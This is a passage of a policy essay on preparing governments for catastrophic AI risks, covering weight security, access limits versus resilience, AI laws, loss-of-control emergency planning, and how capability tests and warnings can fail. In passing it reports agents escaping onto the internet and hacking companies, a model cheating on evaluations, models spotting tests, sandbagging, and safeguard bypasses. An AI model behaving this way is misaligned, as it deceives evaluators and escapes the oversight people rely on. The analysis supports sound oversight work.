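Suppose that AI keeps improving, but Chinese developers follow Meta in keeping their best models private and nobody tries to steal them (the fourth row). A terrorist would have to get past a company's filters or use an old open model. In the earlier example, half of the mask stockpile was worth buying for ordinary pandemics alone, so the other half would be wasted. Reporting duties and expert staff would be worth more than masks, because the main remaining dangers would be a model escaping its developer's control and a few companies or officials abusing abilities that nobody else had.

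The rows aren't equally likely. If the innovation assumption has a 90% chance of holding, diffusion 85% and theft 50%, and the three are independent, model security provides its full benefit in about 8% of cases, part of it in 38% and none in 54%. These odds are illustrative, and they probably understate the value of security, because theft becomes more attractive when good open models are scarce.

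The developer pays for security and the health ministry pays for masks, so a low score for one doesn't free up money for the other. Security can also help contain a rogue model, since a network that makes it hard for a spy to copy the weights also makes it hard for the model to copy itself.

### Limiting access or building resilience

People who want to limit access to dangerous AI disagree with those who would rather build resilience. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and proposes it as the central goal of AI policy. Others use the word loosely. More than 50 experts gave ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* answers that ranged from restoring lost data to satisfying regulators.

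Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a strong case for limiting access, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that rival states can deter one another, but that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. Governments have done so for decades with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by controlling the materials, and catastrophes involving those weapons have been rare.

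Their argument is most convincing in biology. The Institute for Progress explains that attackers mostly lack knowledge and laboratory skill, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment. AI can supply knowledge much faster than it can build factories, so it is likely to help attackers first. How much AI helps them now is uncertain. Studies up to mid-2025 found no significant effect on what novices could do, but models have improved since. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Virologists could still use such a model after proving who they are.

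Hendrycks and colleagues would have developers protect their weights against terrorists and rogue employees, and would leave rival superpowers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They don't want to keep every model from every rival, arguing that stopping the most capable states from stealing weights would take years and could drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. At most of these companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. The draft SL5 standard is much more ambitious, since it is meant to stop even top-priority state operations.

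In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience. They say nonproliferation relies on a single barrier, which rivals can get past within months. To maintain it, governments would have to restrict open models, then public access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If a cheaper training method then made the barrier ineffective, a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

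The internet's first computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the lasting response was better software and faster patching, without limits on who could own a computer. For years, free tools have found software flaws far faster than any person could. Defenders have benefited most from these tools because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. When the US government did restrict a digital technology, encryption, it later had to back down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

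This history is a better guide to hacking than to biology, because we can't patch human biological vulnerabilities the way we patch software. Even in software, the backlog from Project Glasswing shows that finding flaws quickly doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix them.

A delay is also more valuable when defences take longer to build, provided that someone uses the time to build them. Six extra months would cover a quarter of the work on a stockpile that takes 24 months to build. But an American ban on releasing models with expert-level virology skills would gain little time unless China agreed to a similar ban.

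The two sides want many of the same things. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution and that governments should use the time it provides to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They disagree on whether to ban open models and how far governments should go to preserve a lead of a few months.

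In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence. ITPro reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for "societal resilience in the age of AI", so the neglect may be ending. But the money could still miss the hospitals and water companies that need help most.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and thousands of companies to act, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order. This difficulty is a reason to start on resilience early but not to rely on it alone, because a government may fail to organise these defences before it needs them.

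### Whether security concentrates power

Limits on access give someone the power to decide who gets it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that the US government is acquiring this power piece by piece. According to him, officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, without clear legal authority for either action. They also imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, which temporarily took it off the market.

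An executive order has since put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models are a national security matter. It also gives the government about four weeks with a new model before its release. The arrangement is voluntary, but Leicht doubts that any company will dare to refuse. The government plans to classify its decisions about which models are covered, so outsiders will find them hard to challenge.

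He considers the security risks real and doesn't think the officials are acting in bad faith. But he worries that control is moving steadily to intelligence agencies and political appointees through restrictions that each look sensible on their own. If he is right about Glasswing, this control has already made some defenders wait longer for a tool meant to help them.

Leicht would divide power by keeping civilian agencies involved, having Congress set legal limits, and having independent evaluators test models so that intelligence agencies were not the only experts. He also likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the US agency that examines plane crashes, which can demand evidence but can't regulate anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume AI developers partly liable if somebody used their models to do great harm, rather than license them.

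The criticism that mitigations concentrate power applies most strongly to measures that let a few people decide in secret who may use a model. It hardly applies to masks, wastewater testing or software patches. Doing nothing can also concentrate power, since a company that automates its own research could end up with private models far ahead of anything the public can use.

### Five criteria for low-regret measures

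A low-regret measure is one that a government would still be glad to have taken if the danger turned out to be small. The Institute for Progress drew up criteria for such measures after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of AI development. As Fist, Khan and colleagues set out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a measure should:

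- restrict only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse

The Institute says all 23 of its recommendations meet the criteria. One is to give CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. Its staff would work inside AI companies and advise senior officials directly. The proposal restricts nobody, and good testers would be useful for almost any AI risk. It is harder to judge against the fifth criterion, because CAISI would have no power to block a release but would inform export controls, which the government has already used against an American company's model.

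The biological defences hold up best if an assumption fails, because they put no limits on AI and would save lives in a natural pandemic. Screening would slow legitimate laboratories a little, and the Institute wants the rules to keep that burden small.

A third recommendation is for the Department of War, intelligence agencies, CAISI and government-funded research centres to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government building. Testing them would cost little compared with rebuilding every company's data centres, and companies have trade secrets to protect whether or not AI is dangerous. But if the guidelines stay voluntary, companies that follow them will fall behind those that don't, which the fourth criterion is meant to prevent. Making them binding would solve that problem but give security agencies more of the power that Leicht worries about.

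The five criteria don't cover whether a measure works, or whether it works in time. A weak measure may cause no regret only because it does nothing. A planner should add lead time as a sixth criterion and start the slowest useful measures first, which would put masks ahead of most other measures on the list.

### What RAND's experts thought would work

Some measures need a legislature's support as well as a good argument. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, RAND, 2026) reports a three-round online Delphi study of 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. In it, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy judged how desirable and feasible each kind was, and whether it would give developers a reason to make a catastrophe less likely.

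The experts rated most of the 11 kinds of measure as uncertain on both counts, and became more sceptical about feasibility by the end. The two most promising kinds were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought that Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

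Romanosky and colleagues conclude that decision-makers should focus on what they can do without the federal government. They suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI models.

The study covered only ways to influence developers, so it did not assess masks or patching. The panel was also small and answered in January and February 2025, long before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Its advice to look beyond Congress has held up well, since American states have passed the main laws. The panel had a low opinion of mandatory audits, which may soon be tested in Illinois, where a law requiring them takes effect at the start of 2027.

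Congress may do more than the panel expected. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override his veto. Wiblin thinks a few measures might get that many votes, including mandatory incident reports and a requirement to protect model weights from theft.

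### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold California uses. Both the act and the Belfer Center paper set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

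Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes further duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must register with the state, publish a framework that covers the security of their model weights, and regularly submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that size, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

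The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its original timetable let the European Commission begin enforcing them a year later. The Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers who sign this chapter agree to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, to protect their models' weights, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type. The deadline for reporting a theft of weights is five days.

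The two American state laws mostly require developers to describe their safeguards, and set no minimum level of security. They also work only if dangerous models need enormous training runs. If algorithms improve at the slow end of Barnett's estimates, a threefold gain each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in two years. A developer could then build it without being covered by either law.

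Some serious incidents also fall outside the reporting rules. The Institute for Progress finds that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. California, for example, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody is killed or injured. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether each one involved a model in internal use.

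### Emergency plans for loss of control

An official who receives such a report needs to know what to do next. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found that governments and developers had no agreed definition of a loss-of-control incident and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. Early warning relied mainly on developers' own tests. Firewalls and malware scanners might not contain a model that already controlled substantial resources.

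Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and warning signs. Developers would also write down who must be told as an incident gets worse, rehearse those steps, and prepare ways to contain a model quickly.

Emergency managers could begin with an assumption as concrete as Britain's two-week flood. They might assume that an AI agent has copied itself to rented servers in three countries, that its developer can't stop it, and that hospitals must disconnect from the internet for five days. A hospital could then work out which machines would stop working and how to reach its staff. A ministry could find out who has the authority to shut down the servers and who to call in the other two countries. The same exercise would prepare both for an ordinary cyberattack, so it would be worth doing even if no AI agent ever escaped.

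## Testing and revising the assumptions

An official who writes that hospitals will spend five days offline knows the number is an assumption. A few years later, after colleagues have copied it into a dozen other plans, they may mistake it for a finding. To prevent this, planners can keep a register that gives each assumption an owner, a review date, a few signposts that would show it is failing, and a note of what to change if it fails.

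A signpost is an observable event that planners agree in advance to treat as a reason to revise an assumption or start a measure. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND made signposts part of assumption-based planning, a method they developed for the US Army and published in 1993. Agreeing on signposts early matters because people whose budgets depend on an assumption can usually explain away a result that contradicts it.

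### An entry for each assumption

A British health ministry might write these entries in December 2026, using the central values from earlier sections. The owners and dates are illustrative.

| | Innovation | Diffusion | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The time horizon doubles every 4.8 months | Open models are six months behind in hacking | A capable state steals at least one frontier model by December 2029 |
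| Signposts | Several measurements in a row near 3.6 months, or above six | Two leading open releases in a row within four months of the frontier on long simulated attacks | A gang steals weights, or auditors find every frontier developer at SL4 |
| Weak evidence | Flat scores on tests that models have mastered | Scores on tests with public questions | A year with no reported theft |
| Owner | The ministry's chief scientific adviser | An official at the AI Security Institute | An official at the National Cyber Security Centre |
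| Next review | June 2027 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| If it fails | Capability dates move three months earlier or six months later | A gang's access lag falls from nine months to seven | The gang's lag falls to three months, or the plan keeps only top-priority state thefts |

The innovation entry requires several measurements. By June 2027 the central rate implies a horizon of about 74 hours and the fast rate about 104, and a single model's score could easily be wrong by more than the difference. News can justify an early review, but the ministry should wait for new scores before changing the rate. For example, the Harvard Gazette reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models because of safety concerns. The ministry should ask how long the pause will last and whether other companies will join it.

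The diffusion entry can be tested early. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, so a six-month lag would end on 9 January. If no open model has matched its hacking ability by April, the ministry has some reason to lengthen the lag it assumes.

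Theft is the hardest of the three assumptions to monitor, since a state that steals model weights will try to keep it secret. The entry's owner therefore has to rely on security audits and classified briefings. If the ministry's staff can't see those briefings, the entry should be owned by someone who can.

The owner of an assumption generally shouldn't run the programme it justifies. The director of a mask stockpile has a reason to keep believing in the danger, just as a finance official has a reason to stop believing in it. But the owner does need enough authority to reopen the budget, or the review will change the register without changing the spending.

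### What capability tests can miss

Several of these signposts depend on capability tests, which show only the least a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

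Tests are even less reliable for predicting what the next model will do. Developers look for precursors, easier abilities that they expect a model to acquire before dangerous ones. If a model lacks the precursor, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat more capable model before testing again. This works only if a measurable precursor exists and appears early enough for somebody to notice.

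Barnett and Thiergart find little support for either condition. The gap between the two abilities may be shorter than the time between tests, so a developer who tests every six months could miss a three-month warning. Both abilities may also appear at once if they have a common cause. For example, a model might fail at both a simple laboratory protocol and a complete weapons project because it loses track of long tasks. A training method that fixed this could give it both abilities together, as could better tools for a model already in use.

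Thorough testing before release can still catch a dangerous ability that arrived without a precursor. The developer can then keep the model private, which prevents misuse as long as nobody steals the weights. Keeping the model private does not prevent loss of control, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or while the developer uses it internally.

Their paper explains how precursors could fail but doesn't estimate how often they do. The record since 2024 is mixed. In biology, Anthropic had three months' notice that Claude Opus 4 might need stronger safeguards, which was long enough to prepare filters but far too short to build a vaccine factory. In hacking, Mythos Preview arrived seven months ahead of the trend.

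Models have also become harder to test. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often recognise when they are being tested. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, METR reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, causes the more dangerous error of making it look less capable. Testers can sometimes uncover a hidden skill by training the model on examples of the task, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no examples of an attack method that no human has discovered.

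### How late a warning might be

Even if precursors appear in the expected order, tests may detect them late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this delay.

They place all dangers on one scale. The planner cares about a threshold, *y\**, and the best AI model has a true danger level, *y*, which rises over time. The function *r(u)* is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. Over a very small step *du*, the tests miss the danger with probability 1 − *r(u)du*. Multiplying these probabilities for every step between the threshold and the true level gives

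chance of no warning = exp(−∫ *r(u) du*), integrated from *y\** to *y*

In their example, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the chance that the tests have still not detected the crossing by the time danger reaches 10 is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. When they do detect it, they are about 1.5 units late on average. Tests four times as sensitive almost never miss the crossing and detect it half a unit late on average.

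The chance of no warning is much higher if evaluators lack the money or skill to build tests for severe dangers. If sensitivity falls from 0.5 to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. Even the better tests then miss the crossing 9% of the time.

Suppose that danger rises by one unit each time the time horizon doubles, which takes 4.8 months at the central rate. A delay of 1.5 units would then be about seven months. Open models match the frontier model's hacking ability in about six months, so attackers would typically have that ability before the evaluators knew that the frontier model had it.

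These numbers are illustrative, and *r* is hard to measure for real tests. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and assumes that dangers appear in a fixed order from mild to severe, which is close to the assumption Barnett and Thiergart dispute. If they are right, warnings could come even later.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests just beyond the abilities of current models and tests for much more severe dangers. They also describe how staff facing a deadline may dismiss a timely warning as a false positive, then design further tests to justify doing so. Giving each assumption an independent owner provides some protection against this.

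### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer or government promises to take a specified step if a model can do a specified dangerous thing. METR proposed in 2023 that AI companies adopt policies of this kind, and several did. Bova and colleagues note that the policies are voluntary and carry no explicit penalty for companies that break them.

These commitments can avoid part of the evidence dilemma. A sceptic who thinks models are decades away from the threshold gives up little by agreeing to act when one reaches it, and a worried official gets a promise that action will come before the harm.

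They fail when the promised measure takes too long to build. A commitment protects people in time only if

detection lag + lead time ≤ access lag

If the access lag is seven months and patching takes three, the detection lag can be up to four months. The mask stockpile would need a warning threshold that models cross at least 17 months before the dangerous one, even if tests detected the crossing immediately. Nobody has shown that any test gives that much notice.

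Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them, but it had no similar plan for the much stronger security that later thresholds might require, and it eventually promised less. A company that can't build the safeguards it promised in time must halt development or break its promise, and competition gives it a strong reason not to halt.

Planners can still tie a slow measure to evidence by dividing it into stages. A ministry could reserve factory capacity now, order a quarter of its masks when tests find a weak precursor, and order the rest on stronger evidence. It could start measures that are useful anyway on a fixed date, unless the evidence by then shows that the danger is further away. A missed warning would then cost money without leaving hospitals short of masks.

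### Five British scenarios for 2030

A signpost shows that an assumption is failing once events have begun to contradict it. Planners can find out earlier what the failure would do to their plan by running the plan through an imagined future. In the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), British officials describe five such futures:

- Slow Burn: AI progress slows, few organisations adopt it, and security measures contain most harms.
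- Open Frontier: progress slows, but AI is widely used and security measures struggle to contain many harms.
- Augmented Growth: progress continues, people stay involved in most tasks, and international standards keep systems mostly secure.
- Transformation Economy: progress continues, AI displaces many workers, and much of the profit goes abroad.
- Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

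The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

Comparing the first two scenarios is a good test of the innovation assumption. AI progress slows in both, but a ministry could reasonably save money by cutting its defences only in Slow Burn. Cuts would be a mistake in Open Frontier, where attackers are still learning to use the models they have. The ministry should therefore base any cut on how many attacks are succeeding as well as on how fast AI is improving.

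The scenarios leave out any new British policy so that departments can add their own and see what changes. They have no probabilities, and an official who plans only for the middle scenario because it looks moderate has misunderstood them. The questions that define the uncertainties don't mention stolen weights, so a planner testing the theft assumption has to add a theft to each scenario.

Scenarios need review dates too. The office wrote its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later, because AI capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much.

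### RAND's "Day After" games

Unlike readers of a written scenario, players in a game have to choose a response under time pressure, and they discover which facts and powers they lack. RAND has used this method in its "Day After AGI" exercises.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game called Two Moonshots. Players advise the US president, and someone playing the National Security Advisor guides the discussion. The players first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government help because it has passed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

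RAND treats each scenario as both a signpost and a crisis, but the players had trouble interpreting the signposts. They couldn't easily tell whether China's schedule was realistic or whether the company's claim was true. How much time they thought they had depended on how each of them defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive steps that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

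"A company achieves AGI" is a poor signpost for a register of assumptions because officials will argue during a crisis over whether it has happened. A better signpost is "The government's own testers confirm that a model can do these ten tasks", but the government needs testers to use it.

In a second report from the series, Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) cover seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND's own researchers, played the president's most senior security advisers. In the games, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Notetakers recorded every discussion on a standard form so that the researchers could compare the games.

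The players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They also found that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear channels to federal agencies.

Games like these can't show how likely a crisis is, since the designers decide what happens. The players may also behave differently from serving officials whose careers depend on the outcome. Games are better evidence about gaps in a plan. If players in several runs look for the same telephone number or legal power and can't find it, the ministry can check whether it exists.

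### A pre-mortem of a terrorist attack

In a pre-mortem, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein, planners imagine that their plan has already failed and explain how. The exercise makes it easier for junior staff to raise doubts because it requires them to find fault.

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, 15 October 2026), Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues apply the pre-mortem method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it, and sketch two hypothetical examples. Including distributors is sensible because a site that hosts open models makes decisions that neither the developer nor the government controls.

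The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. Writing them down before an attack will make it harder for people to claim afterwards that it proved them right. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he hopes the work will help prevent an attack or, failing that, speed up an informed discussion that prevents a second or third.

Predictions about how the first attack will happen are weak signposts because nobody can check them until the attack has happened. A planner needs to look for events that would have to come before it. Casper's expectation about open models and Christmas describes one such event and includes a date.

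### Britain's influenza plan

Before Covid-19, Britain had a pandemic strategy, a risk register and a programme of exercises. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded, in its July 2024 report on the first module, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The British government's only pandemic strategy was written in 2011 for influenza. Officials expected a new flu virus to spread whatever the government did, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. They gave much less thought to stopping transmission through mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. The 2017 risk register included new infectious diseases other than flu, but its estimate was that an outbreak would cause up to 100 deaths in Britain. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people there.

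Influenza was a reasonable scenario to plan for, but planners were wrong to base their expectations of every other pandemic on it. The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

The SARS outbreak of 2003, eight years before the strategy, should have prompted a review. SARS, a coronavirus disease, spread to more than two dozen countries, and health workers stopped it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. If officials had kept a register with the signpost "a respiratory virus other than flu spreads between people in several countries", they would have had reason to ask whether Britain could do the same. They had another chance in 2016, when Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a related disease. The exercise raised the need for quarantine and contact tracing, but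 nobody had to change the strategy in response.

### The one percent doctrine

American leaders made nearly the opposite mistake after September 2001. Bergen (2026) recounts in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* how much Vice President Dick Cheney came to fear a chemical or biological attack. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney wanted the government to respond as if it were certain.

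The threat had some basis. Bergen notes that in May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using such weapons against large numbers of American civilians. Under the break-even rule, a 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a city can also justify a great deal of spending.

Treating a 1% chance as a certainty reduces the expected waste in the break-even rule, (1 − p) × C, to zero. Any measure that prevents any harm then passes the test, whatever it costs. Planners who assume that a model will be stolen also treat an uncertain event as certain, but they still have to compare the cost of each defence with the chance that it will be needed.

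The doctrine also made no allowance for evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 for several reasons, but its main public argument was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was seeking nuclear ones. United Nations inspectors had returned the previous November and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding an active programme. Western intelligence tips had led them to some of the sites. Each empty site was a sign that the intelligence might be wrong, but American leaders had never said how many empty sites would change their minds. After the invasion, American searchers found no stockpiles either.

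### The American reversals of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up voluntary reviews of new models before their release. Officials had 60 days to develop the classified hacking tests that the National Security Agency would use to decide which models to cover. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

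Ten days later the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, though the company understood that the concern involved a way to bypass something in the model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

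On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, it lifted the directive on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Fable 5 returned to the public, but Newsday reports that Mythos 5 went back only to American organisations that the government had approved.

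Officials had good reason to worry about a bypass in a model with such strong hacking skills. But the agency's threshold wasn't due until 1 August, so they had no agreed standard for imposing or ending the ban. The ban also hurt defenders. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered security staff at international partners, and that the European Union lost its offer of access to Mythos within days of receiving it.

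Erratic responses can also cut off the information that signposts depend on. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a company that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model may now hesitate to tell the government. They add that Anthropic considered the bypass common to many openly available models. If so, a comparison with those models would have shown within days that the ban was achieving little.

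The error was already visible when the president signed the order. The review covered the weeks before a release and included no plan for responding if somebody got past the safeguards of a model already on the market. Such bypasses are routine. The Center for AI Safety reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 before its public release, it found ways around the hacking safeguards within hours. If officials had spent two hours in May playing out such a bypass, they would probably have noticed that nobody knew who should decide what to do, or on what evidence.
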